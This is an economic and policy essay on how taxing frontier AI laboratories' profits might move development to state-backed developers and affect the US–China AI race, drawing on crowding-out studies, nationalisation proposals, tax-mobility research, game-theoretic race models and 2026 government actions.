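Other studies have found that government spending can reduce companies' research. Ngo and Stanfield (2020), in *Does Government Spending Crowd Out R&D Investment?*, found that when federal spending rises, firms that depend on government business do more research, but their competitors and the industry as a whole do less. Atanassov and Nanda, in *Crowding-Out Innovation*, found that companies cut research after unexpected increases in defence spending. The cuts were largest at firms that were short of finance, which suggests that government borrowing had taken money those firms would otherwise have raised.

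These results are compatible with crowding in, because the two studies that found a fall looked at federal or defence spending in general, most of which buys goods and services and does not train researchers. A government that borrowed heavily to buy AI services could therefore make it harder for a laboratory such as OpenAI to raise finance, even while the government's research grants helped.

All of this research measures how companies respond to public money, but displacement depends on whether governments spend more when private research falls. If public and private projects competed for a fixed number of scientists and chips, a tax that shrank private laboratories would free some of both, and public projects could grow on the same budget. If public and private research rise together, public projects are unlikely to replace private ones automatically. Public projects might even suffer,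 since they would have fewer industrial partners and fewer experienced people to hire.

If a government raised its research funding after a tax, crowding in would lead companies to add some research of their own, so the government would need less money to restore the old pace. Scarce chips weaken this effect in AI because private laboratories cannot buy the chips that go into public computers.

There is one sign that American public research adjusts to private research. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third* (2026) reports that the administration's 2027 proposal would reduce the Pentagon's research spending by $4.5 billion, and that technology companies' willingness to pay for their own research might soften the effect. If officials cut research because companies are doing more, they might restore it when companies do less. But restoring $4.5 billion would replace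 very little of what the large AI companies spend.

Even a very large public programme may create private competitors. During the Second World War, the federal Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to invent radar equipment, medicines and other technologies. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, found that the office's spending created clusters of technology businesses across the United States and increased high-tech start-ups and jobs there until at least the 1970s.

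### When the same company relies more on the state

A company can become more dependent on government even if no new public laboratory is built. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, found that firms invest in research to improve their chances of winning profitable federal contracts. A tax on private profits would make those contracts relatively more attractive if it exempted the profits from them.

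The contracts can also be worth far more than their face value. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) examined how share prices reacted to every federal research contract awarded to an American listed company between 1984 and 2015. On average, the company's market value rose by 19 times the contract's maximum payout. Investors were valuing the later production orders that the government would probably give the same firm without competition.

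At that multiple, a Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling would be worth $3.8 billion to its holder. That one-time value would cover about nine months of a 50% tax on Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of adjusted profit. Even on this generous estimate, a first contract would not offset most of the tax.

The average probably overstates the value to an AI developer. Only 7.5% of the firms received a contract that ranked in the top quarter by return. The gains came from later production contracts only where there was no competition and the winner was large or did its own manufacturing. The Pentagon deliberately buys AI from several suppliers, which makes a guaranteed market less likely.

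A developer could also come to rely on the state as a shareholder. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

### Nationalisation if investors stop paying

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe how private laboratories could become public ones. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never make lasting profits because their models are expensive to train and lose their lead within months. The leading models perform similarly, which pushes prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse.

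If investors gave up on the AI companies and they began to fail, Schneier and Sanders would have the government step in. Research would move to something like a national laboratory under Congress, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity. They note that Congress already oversees a research portfolio of $200 billion a year, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories.

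A profits tax could contribute to such a collapse. Investors fund a loss-making laboratory because they expect profits later, so a tax on those profits lowers what they will pay for its shares today. The lower price would also make the laboratory cheaper for a government to buy.

Anthropic's listing, three months after the article appeared, attracted orders for many times the shares on offer, which counts against the premise, at least for that company. OpenAI fits the argument better because it loses money. Its operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 was more than twice the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, so a state-backed developer with similar losses would need a large new sum from Congress each year, or would have to raise prices or do less research.

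Staff might leave a nationalised laboratory. Schneier and Sanders want to set pay in line with the civil service, and accept that people who dislike this can leave for any private laboratories that still pay more. If Google and Meta were still hiring, nationalising OpenAI could move much of its research to them. Schneier and Sanders also want to limit training according to its public costs and benefits, so the public laboratory would do less training than the private ones it replaced.

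The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to public ownership on principle, so its objection applies whether or not the companies fail. The free-market think tank argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth, and that the country should reject such calls for AI too.

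Other supporters of nationalisation would not wait for a financial collapse. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A government that accepted this argument would take over the laboratories because they were powerful, and a tax on their profits would have little influence on the decision.

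### How taxes move people and profits

Some leading inventors move because of taxes. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records to track inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 and compared their moves with top income tax rates. They focused on the top 1%, whose patents had received an average of 1,019 citations, compared with 11 for the median inventor.

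The main difficulty was that a country's taxes can change at the same time as its economy or immigration rules. The economists therefore compared the top 1% of inventors with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups experienced the same national changes, but fewer inventors in the second group earned enough to pay the top tax rate.

Foreign star inventors responded to top tax rates much more than domestic ones did. For each 1% rise in the share of extra income that top earners keep after tax, the number of foreign star inventors in a country rose by about 1%, and the number of domestic ones by only about 0.03%. If a country raised its top income tax rate from 40% to 50%, top earners would keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a drop of about 17%. The country could expect about 17% fewer foreign star inventors but only about 0.5% fewer domestic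 ones.

Those figures are for personal income tax, which an AI profits tax would leave unchanged. A profits tax could still lower researchers' pay by reducing the value of the shares that laboratories give them. Akcigit and colleagues found no significant effect of capital gains taxes on migration after accounting for income tax, which suggests that inventors respond less to taxes on their shares than to taxes on their wages. They also found that inventors at multinationals were more likely to take advantage of lower taxes elsewhere, but inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax if their company did much of its research there.

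A later study by Moretti and Wilson, which covers taxes on companies as well as people, tracks star scientists' moves between American states. For each 1% change in the share of profit that companies keep after state corporate tax, these moves changed by about 1.9% in the long run. A federal tax would apply in every state, so the relevant moves are those out of the country. The figure is probably too high for these, because a scientist who moves from California to Texas needs no visa and can take a job with the same employer.

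Companies can move profits more easily than people. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinationals can transfer ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. If an American developer sold the rights to a model to an Irish subsidiary, some of its profit would move to Ireland and the Treasury would lose revenue, but the researchers and computers developing its models would stay in California. A token tax charged where customers use the model avoids this problem, because transferring ownership doesn't change where the customers are.

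Taxes on physical inputs are more likely than taxes on profits to move the computing itself. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead companies to look for the cheapest jurisdiction and send computation abroad. A data centre can serve customers in another country, so a high American electricity tax might push computation to Canada or the Gulf with little loss to users.

If the United States replaced private AI research with a public project, that would not necessarily draw scientists away from other countries. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected changes in American research budgets from 1980 to 2019. After increases, private research abroad rose modestly, and there was no sign that researchers left other OECD countries for the United States. Productivity in 69 foreign economies also rose,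 but the effect took about 12 years to peak, which is far too slow to settle a race in which rivals are months apart.

### What ties frontier development to one country

Frontier development is harder to move than most research because it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place. According to Irwin and colleagues, a few rich countries hold most of these chips. Chips for the Gulf need an American export licence, and Washington could refuse one to a company that was leaving to avoid tax. In 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals, so it could probably also stop a developer from taking its models abroad.

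Electricity is another constraint. A new campus needs a grid connection or its own power station, and either takes years to build. Staff also make a laboratory hard to move, since they would need visas and homes abroad, and some would join a rival in San Francisco instead.

Companies have also committed to American sites for years ahead. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, quotes Google's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which include $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. Not all of this is for AI or for the United States, but a company with such contracts cannot leave quickly.

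These ties weaken over time. Google spent about 65% of its technical spending in the quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A permanent tax would therefore have little effect on location at first, but Google could put its next generation of servers elsewhere.

The lead in AI can also move abroad without any company relocating, if Chinese laboratories catch up while American ones slow down. China's shortage of advanced chips limits this too.

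### Private and state spending compared

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That is nearly three times the total of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter.

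No official total exists for state spending on AI, but the main American items add up to about $9 billion. These are average annual obligations on federal AI contracts ($2.9 billion), the 2027 request for AI supercomputers ($1.2 billion), and the Genesis Mission ($5 billion, counted as if the government spent it all in one year). Capital spending by the four companies is about 80 times as large.

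| US$ billion | One year | Share of private spending |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four American companies, 2026 | about 730 | 100% |
| Identifiable American public money | about 9 | 1% |
| The same, with the highest Chinese and Gulf estimates | about 75 | 10% |

The last row adds Bank of America's upper estimate of Chinese government capital spending on AI in 2025 and the largest amount UAE funds were discussing for OpenAI. Secret programmes would raise the totals. Tax relief for the large American technology companies is worth about as much as the last row, but companies receive it for their own spending, so Congress could not use it to staff a public laboratory.

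If a tax reduced the four companies' spending by a tenth, the government would need about $73 billion a year to make up the difference. That is eight times the identifiable American total and more than a third of the federal research portfolio. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. If they do plan to spend that much, a tax could cut the amount by a quarter and still leave spending above its 2026 level.

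The United States could afford to replace private spending on AI if it treated AI as an emergency. In the Second World War it invested about a sixth of a year's output in industry, and the same share today would be roughly $5 trillion. The present gap between public and private spending therefore results from Congress's spending choices, and a war or a serious fear of losing to China could change it quickly.

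Companies have also become more dependent on outside finance. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. For Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the third quarter. A tax that took cash from these companies would force them to borrow more or build less, and make government loan guarantees more valuable.

### Which taxes could cause displacement

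The state has little private investment to replace unless a tax drives a large part of it away. Whether a tax does that depends at least as much on how it treats losses and deductions as on its rate.

Take the earlier example of ten developers that each spend $100 million, only one of which succeeds. Investors need an average of $110 million back for each $100 million. Suppose now that AI is lucrative enough to return an average of $200 million, so the winner brings in $2 billion. Its accounts show a profit of $1.89 billion above the normal return on its own stake. If a tax takes a share t of that and gives the losers nothing, the expected return on each stake is

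200 − 189t

This falls below $110 million when t exceeds 48%, and investors stop funding the laboratories.

| Average return on $100 million before tax | Tax rate at which investors leave |
|---|---|
| $150 million | 29% |
| $200 million | 48% |
| $300 million | 66% |

Investors would tolerate a higher tax rate if success were more common. If five of the ten developers succeeded and the average return were $200 million, investors would stay at rates up to 62%. A profits tax of about 50% could therefore drive out specialist laboratories if it gave no relief for losses, but would not if it gave full relief.

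Much of their work would probably go to Google or Meta, which can deduct failed projects from other profits, before it went to the state. Private finance as a whole would shrink only if the tax also applied to large companies and limited their deductions.

For a profitable company that can write off its servers immediately, raising the tax rate to 50% does not change the return a new server must earn. If Congress also required companies to write off servers over the ordinary depreciation schedule, the required return would rise by about 12%. Even the lowest estimate in research on the global minimum tax, that investment falls 4% for each 1% rise in its cost, would imply a fall of between a third and a half. On $730 billion of annual spending, that is at least $240 billion a year.

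The actual fall would probably be smaller while chips and buildings are scarce. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. When a company wants more capacity than it can get, a tax can lower its demand without reducing its purchases.

The proposals now before Congress are mostly too small or too narrow to move development to state-backed developers. An excess profits tax that exempted a normal return on capital would collect little from Anthropic now, and a 3% tax on revenue would leave the company most of its adjusted operating profit. A 15% revenue tax would take all of that profit unless Anthropic raised its prices, so private investors might withdraw.

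Sanders's share levy could move development to state-backed developers if investors expected another levy every few years. A developer with large losses might then be able to get funding only from the state.

Displacement is therefore most plausible where a government determined to stay ahead in AI permanently taxes the profits of all frontier developers at roughly 50% or more, gives little relief for losses and doesn't let them write off investment immediately. That government would have cheaper options than building its own laboratory. It could restore the write-off, guarantee the developers' debts or pay them more for their models, and the same companies would then continue with more public money.

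## Whether state-backed developers race harder

Moving AI development to state-backed developers would speed up the race only if they had a stronger race motive than the companies they replaced. A race motive is a reason to develop faster than rivals even if that makes development less safe. Companies have one because they expect to profit from being first. States have their own reasons to race, and how strongly those reasons affect a developer depends on the kind of backing it receives.

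### What a state gains by being first

A company that comes second can still make money in a growing market, but military advantage is relative. If the United States and China improve their cyber weapons by the same amount, neither gets ahead. A tax on profits doesn't reduce a military advantage, because the advantage isn't income. To gain one, a government may also accept losses that shareholders would refuse.

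A state also has more to lose from a disaster. A company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a government has to deal with the harm to its whole population.

These differences pull in opposite directions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and pausing to make it safe. In a simplified version, a safe win is worth 1, coming second is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C. Racing brings a catastrophe with probability k. If the rival pauses, a state that races is sure to finish first, while one that also pauses finishes first half the time. Racing is then worth (1 − k) − kC and pausing is worth 1 − W/2, so racing pays if

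k(1 + C) < W/2

Roussel and colleagues set k at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. The same comparison also applies to companies. The other numbers below are illustrative.

| | W | C | k | Gain from racing, W/2 | Cost of racing, k(1 + C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.23 | Race |
| State | 1 | 3 | 15% | 0.50 | 0.60 | Pause |
| State that sees less danger | 1 | 3 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | Race |

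A 50% tax on the company's gains would halve the value of winning. If its investors could not deduct their losses in a catastrophe, C would double to 1 and the company would be indifferent between racing and pausing. The tax would not change either state's choice. In this example, a state is more cautious than a company only if it believes the danger is real.

### Funding, buying, owning and directing

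A state that only funds a developer, for example through tax relief or unconditional grants, does little to make the company share the state's motives. The company has more to spend but still decides what to build.

When a state buys AI models, its aims become part of the developer's prize. If the Pentagon paid most for whichever AI model gave it the largest lead over China, that payment would count toward G, the state benefit in the model of a developer's spending. The developer would then value that lead at what the contract was worth, which at present is not very much.

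Ownership gives the state a financial interest in the developer's growth, but a small non-voting stake gives it no control over research. A state that directs a developer sets the developer's goals, budget and deadlines. The developer then fully takes on the state's motive to race, along with any caution the state has.

A government can direct some of a company's decisions without owning it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that the administration can use export controls and emergency economic powers against AI companies without congressional approval, which nationalisation would need.

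### Why state backing might speed up the race

American leaders describe AI as a contest with China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that his administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches humans at most mental tasks.

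Federal spending falls short of these ambitions. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over four years, or nearly 1% of the country's output in 1945. The same share today would be about $270 billion, or nearly $70 billion a year, compared with roughly $9 billion of identifiable public money for AI.

State projects are also more likely to be secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. In a classified project, outside researchers could not test the models, and staff who found a danger could not publish it. Rival governments would have to guess how far the project had got, and might speed up in case it was close to succeeding.

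A state-backed developer can also survive losses that would bankrupt a company, and it does not need customers, who sometimes reward safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that competing developers examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and may win customers with safer products. A single government project would lack these incentives.

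The Manhattan Project shows how a state programme can outlast its original reason. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German army had given up on making one by 1942, and in late 1944 American investigators found documents showing how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The project's scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, later testified that his laboratory had never worked harder to speed up than after the surrender.

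The Manhattan Project continued partly out of inertia and partly because the United States was still at war with Japan. But a new purpose replaced the original one, and nobody had made the project's continuation depend on evidence about German progress.

The current American motive to race may also rest on a mistaken view of China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least openly. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, so private developers may be strengthening the state's motive to race as well as responding to it. The US government has not always acted as if it were in a race, either. For example, it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

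The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's approach as "state steering". Beijing wants AI to spread through industry and public services, and taking over a leading laboratory could drive away the researchers it needs. The Chinese company Alibaba has been more explicit than Beijing about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that its chief executive announced a plan to reach it, and that an American think tank cited the plan as a reason not to pause. The public evidence does not show that state backing in China has produced a stronger motive to race than private finance has, though it does not rule out a secret Chinese programme.

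### Why it might slow the race

A government should care more than a company about accidents that harm its own citizens, but governments have accepted such harm for military advantage. The United States tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and fallout reached people living downwind. Congress did not create a compensation scheme for them until 1990. Officials who approve a risky project may also have left office before anyone is harmed.

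A government can also merge rival projects, so that American laboratories no longer race one another. This would not end the race with China, and teams inside the merged project might still compete. Forethought adds that regulation could reduce racing between private companies without a merger.

A state can also halt a programme. A company that stops alone loses business to its rivals, but a government can stop all the companies in its territory and ask other governments to do the same. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme, and a treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. But the treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

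### What Washington did in 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Officials lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

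The government believed users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited.

Later in June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The model became public on 9 July, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026).

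Accounts differ on whether OpenAI could have refused. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official says that no permission "is required or granted" and that an order Trump signed on 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. Fortune (2026) reports that the order lets companies volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' early access, and that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model without approval. The government had also just forced the models of OpenAI's main competitor offline.

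In both cases the company wanted a wide release sooner than the government did. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reports. These episodes suggest that government influence doesn't always push developers to go faster.

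The restrictions mainly concerned who could use finished models, so they do not show that Washington wanted to slow AI development. The order to Anthropic may have interrupted some research, since it covered the company's foreign staff, but it lasted only 18 days. A government that wanted to stay ahead would also keep a powerful model away from foreigners. According to The Cairo Review, reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

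The government has pushed developers on as well, but mostly for fewer limits on military use, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They did not announce a pause in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

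The NSA had reportedly also asked that only a small team coordinating with the agency do any further work, so some of the research would continue under closer state control. The agency protects American communications and breaks into those of other countries, so it has reasons both to repair such weaknesses and to keep them secret. A pause in private research could therefore either improve safety or help the state compete in the race.

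Talks with China have produced few commitments. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

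The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government has accepted a limit on training or let the other inspect its data centres. The two governments have shown they can discuss the problem, which private companies cannot do on their behalf, but the talks have not yet slowed either country's developers.

### The debate over a government-led project

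The case for an American project rests on the value of a large lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country far ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety. If it expected to reach superintelligence a year before China, it could pause for several months and still finish first. This works only if the lead is real, the government is willing to give some of it up, and China neither steals the technology nor attacks the project. Rendall and colleagues question whether the US government would use the time for safety, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

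Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the two main premises of the argument for racing but conclude against it. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence. The United States would lose its lead if China could steal the technology, and if China could not, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished.

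Even if the project survived, a technology strong enough to defeat a great power's military would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. If the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that both states would prefer to hold back as long as each trusted the other to do so. Their example gives each state the following payoffs:

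| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If a state believes the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, so inspections would not have to be perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above one half. If mutual restraint were still worth 10 but racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

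The conclusion therefore depends on which payoffs are assumed. Roussel and colleagues find that mutual restraint becomes stable when governments fear a catastrophe enough, but that closely matched states that fear it less will race. They think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving as concern grows. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

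Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected. They argued that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its enormous data centres, but companies now use very large data centres for ordinary commercial models too. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

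In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite such attacks.

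This kind of deterrence works only if a government can detect a dangerous project in time, damage it badly enough, and convince its rival that it would risk retaliation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney disputed the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes it would need. Rendall and colleagues also doubt cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power starting a war over research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

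Forethought leans against merging Western AI projects into one, but stresses that it is uncertain. Pooling computing power could increase the American lead, but bureaucracy could reduce it, and China might merge its own projects in response. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment. Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power, and that a government could later ignore the checks it had set up.

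These arguments mostly concern a formal project, but governments can also take control gradually. In this "soft nationalisation", officials first require information about models, then set conditions on their release, and later bring laboratories into classified work. An article in The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will continue this approach because it gives the state authority without the legal and financial problems of ownership. A crisis such as a Chinese breakthrough could still lead to a full takeover.

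Soft nationalisation gives officials more ways to slow a developer down or speed it up. It can also alarm China before any formal project exists, because Beijing may see each new tie between the US government and a laboratory as part of an effort to contain it. Unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones, which would put more pressure on Washington to stop restricting its own companies.

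### How the form of backing changes the motive

A secret, state-directed project aimed at a decisive lead over a rival would strengthen the race motive most. Contracts that reward only the most capable model would also strengthen it, by increasing the winner's advantage. So would guarantees that protect investors when a developer fails. In the earlier example, a guarantee covering the investors' whole loss would reduce the company's cost of racing from 0.23 to 0.15.

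Tax relief and unconditional grants give developers more money to act on their existing motive. Most American support takes these forms, so a tax that made companies rely more on that support would not by itself give them the state's reasons to race.

State backing can weaken the motive to race if the government buys only models that have passed safety tests, or divides its purchases among several developers so that the one in second place still earns revenue. Public control could weaken the motive further if it came with an agreement that rival states could verify. Without such an agreement, whether a state-directed project raced would depend on how dangerous its officials believed the technology to be. The state in the example races if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 12.5% and pauses if its estimate is higher.
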